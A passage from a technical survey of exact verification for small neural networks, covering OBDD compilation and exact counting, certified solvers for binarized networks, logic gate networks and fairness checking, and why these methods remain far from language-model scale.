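How hard a region is to compile seems to depend more on the width of the network's first layer than on the number of images in the region. When the first layer of the 784-pixel network had 30 neurons instead of 50, the average time for six flips fell from three hours to four minutes. On a network with 100 pixels and a single layer of 100 hidden neurons, the tool ran out of memory at six flips for all ten test images, although each region had only 1.3 billion images.

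A likely reason large images cause so little trouble is that each flip changes a first-layer neuron's sum by only 2. Six flips change it by at most 12, so any such neuron whose sum is more than 12 from its threshold has the same output throughout the region. With 784 inputs, many sums may be that far away.

The network with the narrower first layer had an accuracy of 88.23%. For eight of the ten test images, the tool proved that no change to six or fewer pixels would cause a misclassification. The network already misclassified the image of a five, and changing a single pixel was enough to make it misclassify the image of a one.

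An OBDD also gives exact counts, which Zhang and colleagues used to check an earlier tool that estimates how many images in a region a network misclassifies. The estimates were supposed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true number at least 80% of the time, but 89 of 115 (77%) were. Compiling and counting exactly was 5 to 1,340 times faster than estimating.

### Solvers for binarized networks

In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) use a solver instead of compiling. They describe the networks that earlier solving methods could handle as "toy-sized", with hundreds of neurons and a few layers. One obstacle is that even a few hundred neurons can translate into millions of clauses. Their solver avoids this by working directly with conditions of the form "at least k of these n literals are true".

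When the solver finds no counterexample, it also produces a proof that a separate program can check, which is useful because solvers have bugs. Yang and colleagues found one in their own solver while building the proof checker, and they note that tools in the annual competitions for verifying neural networks have repeatedly reported wrong results. With binarized networks, rounding also can't make the deployed program differ from the formula, because the sums are whole numbers.

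On 125 robustness questions where no counterexample exists, the solver answered all of them and the checker confirmed 124 of the answers. A leading solver that worked from clauses answered 77.

To count counterexamples, Yang and colleagues add random parity conditions, each ruling out about half of the remaining counterexamples. If n remain after m conditions, the estimate is $n \times 2^m$. On 960 counting problems, this method finished 868, while an exact counter finished 424. When the program also had to produce a certificate and have it checked, it finished 827. The certificate shows that the program carried out the method correctly, but the estimate can still be wrong by chance.

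### Networks trained as circuits

A logic gate network is a circuit from the start. Each gate has two inputs and computes one of the 16 Boolean functions of two variables. In the basic design, which Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, the wiring is random and fixed, and training chooses only the functions. During training, each gate outputs a weighted average of real-valued versions of all 16 functions, such as ab for "A and B" and a + b − 2ab for "A or B but not both". Afterwards, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight. The last layer's gates are divided into groups, one per class, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

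These networks do well on simple images. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested six-layer networks on photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The main network had 256,000 gates per layer, or about 1.5 million in total. It did nearly as well as a small conventional network when there were up to 100 classes, but fell behind when there were more. One probable cause is that each gate has only two inputs, so after six layers an output can depend on at most 64 of the 9,216 input bits.

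Making the networks bigger does not reliably improve accuracy. When Brändle and colleagues doubled the layer size to 512,000 gates, accuracy did not improve significantly. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that as they added filters made of small trees of gates, more and more of the filters computed similar functions. To counter this, they added a small logic circuit that selects which group of gates to use for each image. The resulting networks reached 99.10% accuracy on handwritten digits and 70.28% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but only 13.35% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that logic gate networks are still less accurate than conventional ones. Adding layers can also stop improving accuracy or even reduce it, although *On the Depth Scalability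 of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) reports a wiring scheme with which accuracy on CIFAR-10 keeps rising as layers are added.

Truth-table networks are a related design in which each filter reads so few bits that one can write out its whole truth table. Park and colleagues compared lightweight models on handwritten digits. A truth-table network reached 98.02% accuracy, and their own network reached 98.25% with about one thirtieth as many bit operations.

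For these models, turning the weights into a circuit takes no extra work, and the circuit is exactly the program that runs. But the circuit is not usually tractable, so one still has to compile it further or give it to a solver, as with the circuits that Ji and Darwiche build from random forests.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, use a solver to check fairness over all possible inputs. They encode two copies of the network and give them inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender. The solver looks for a pair of inputs that the copies classify differently, with the first copy's confidence above a chosen level. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the 1s in the last layer. If no such pair exists, changing the attribute never changes a decision made with confidence above that level. With the level set to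 zero, this condition is Darwiche and Hirth's definition of an unbiased classifier with one protected feature.

The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and learned from tables of personal data with 7 to 16 features. With a limit of eight hours, Kresse and colleagues found the lowest safe confidence level for every network on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, German Credit, the solver ran out of time on most networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Widening the last layer slowed the solver much more than widening the earlier layers, probably because the solver has to count and compare the votes there.

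According to Kresse and colleagues, earlier work on truth-table networks had verified only local robustness, meaning robustness around particular inputs. Their fairness study required checking all pairs of inputs, which is much more demanding, and the largest networks they checked have 900 gates. Brändle and colleagues trained their main network for photographs with about 1.5 million gates, over a thousand times as many.

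### The distance to language models

The 36-pixel network that Zhang and colleagues compiled in full has 790 one-bit weights. Their largest network, which they compiled only around individual images, has about 47,000. Large language models have billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. A trillion-parameter model is more than a billion times larger than the first network and some 20 million times larger than the second.

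Language models also have larger inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token takes 16 bits to encode, so a text of 1,000 tokens has 16,000 binary inputs, compared with 256 for the digit network. Because tokens are discrete, the model's choice of the most likely next token has a finite truth table for texts of limited length. But the steps in between are not Boolean, because the values that neurons pass to one another are not limited to zero and one.

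Compiling even one neuron would be hard. Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of 4,096 16-bit integers, using 8-bit weights, and we want to compile only whether the sum is positive. The neuron then has 65,536 binary inputs, and the grid of running sums used for small integer weights would have around $10^{15}$ nodes before merging. A better construction might need far fewer nodes, but it would still describe only one neuron out of millions.

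None of these studies compiled any part of a large language model exactly. The automata and hidden Markov models used in place of language models only approximate them. Yang and colleagues suggest certifying large binarized language models as future work, and Park and colleagues say that extending logic gate networks to the scale of language models remains challenging.
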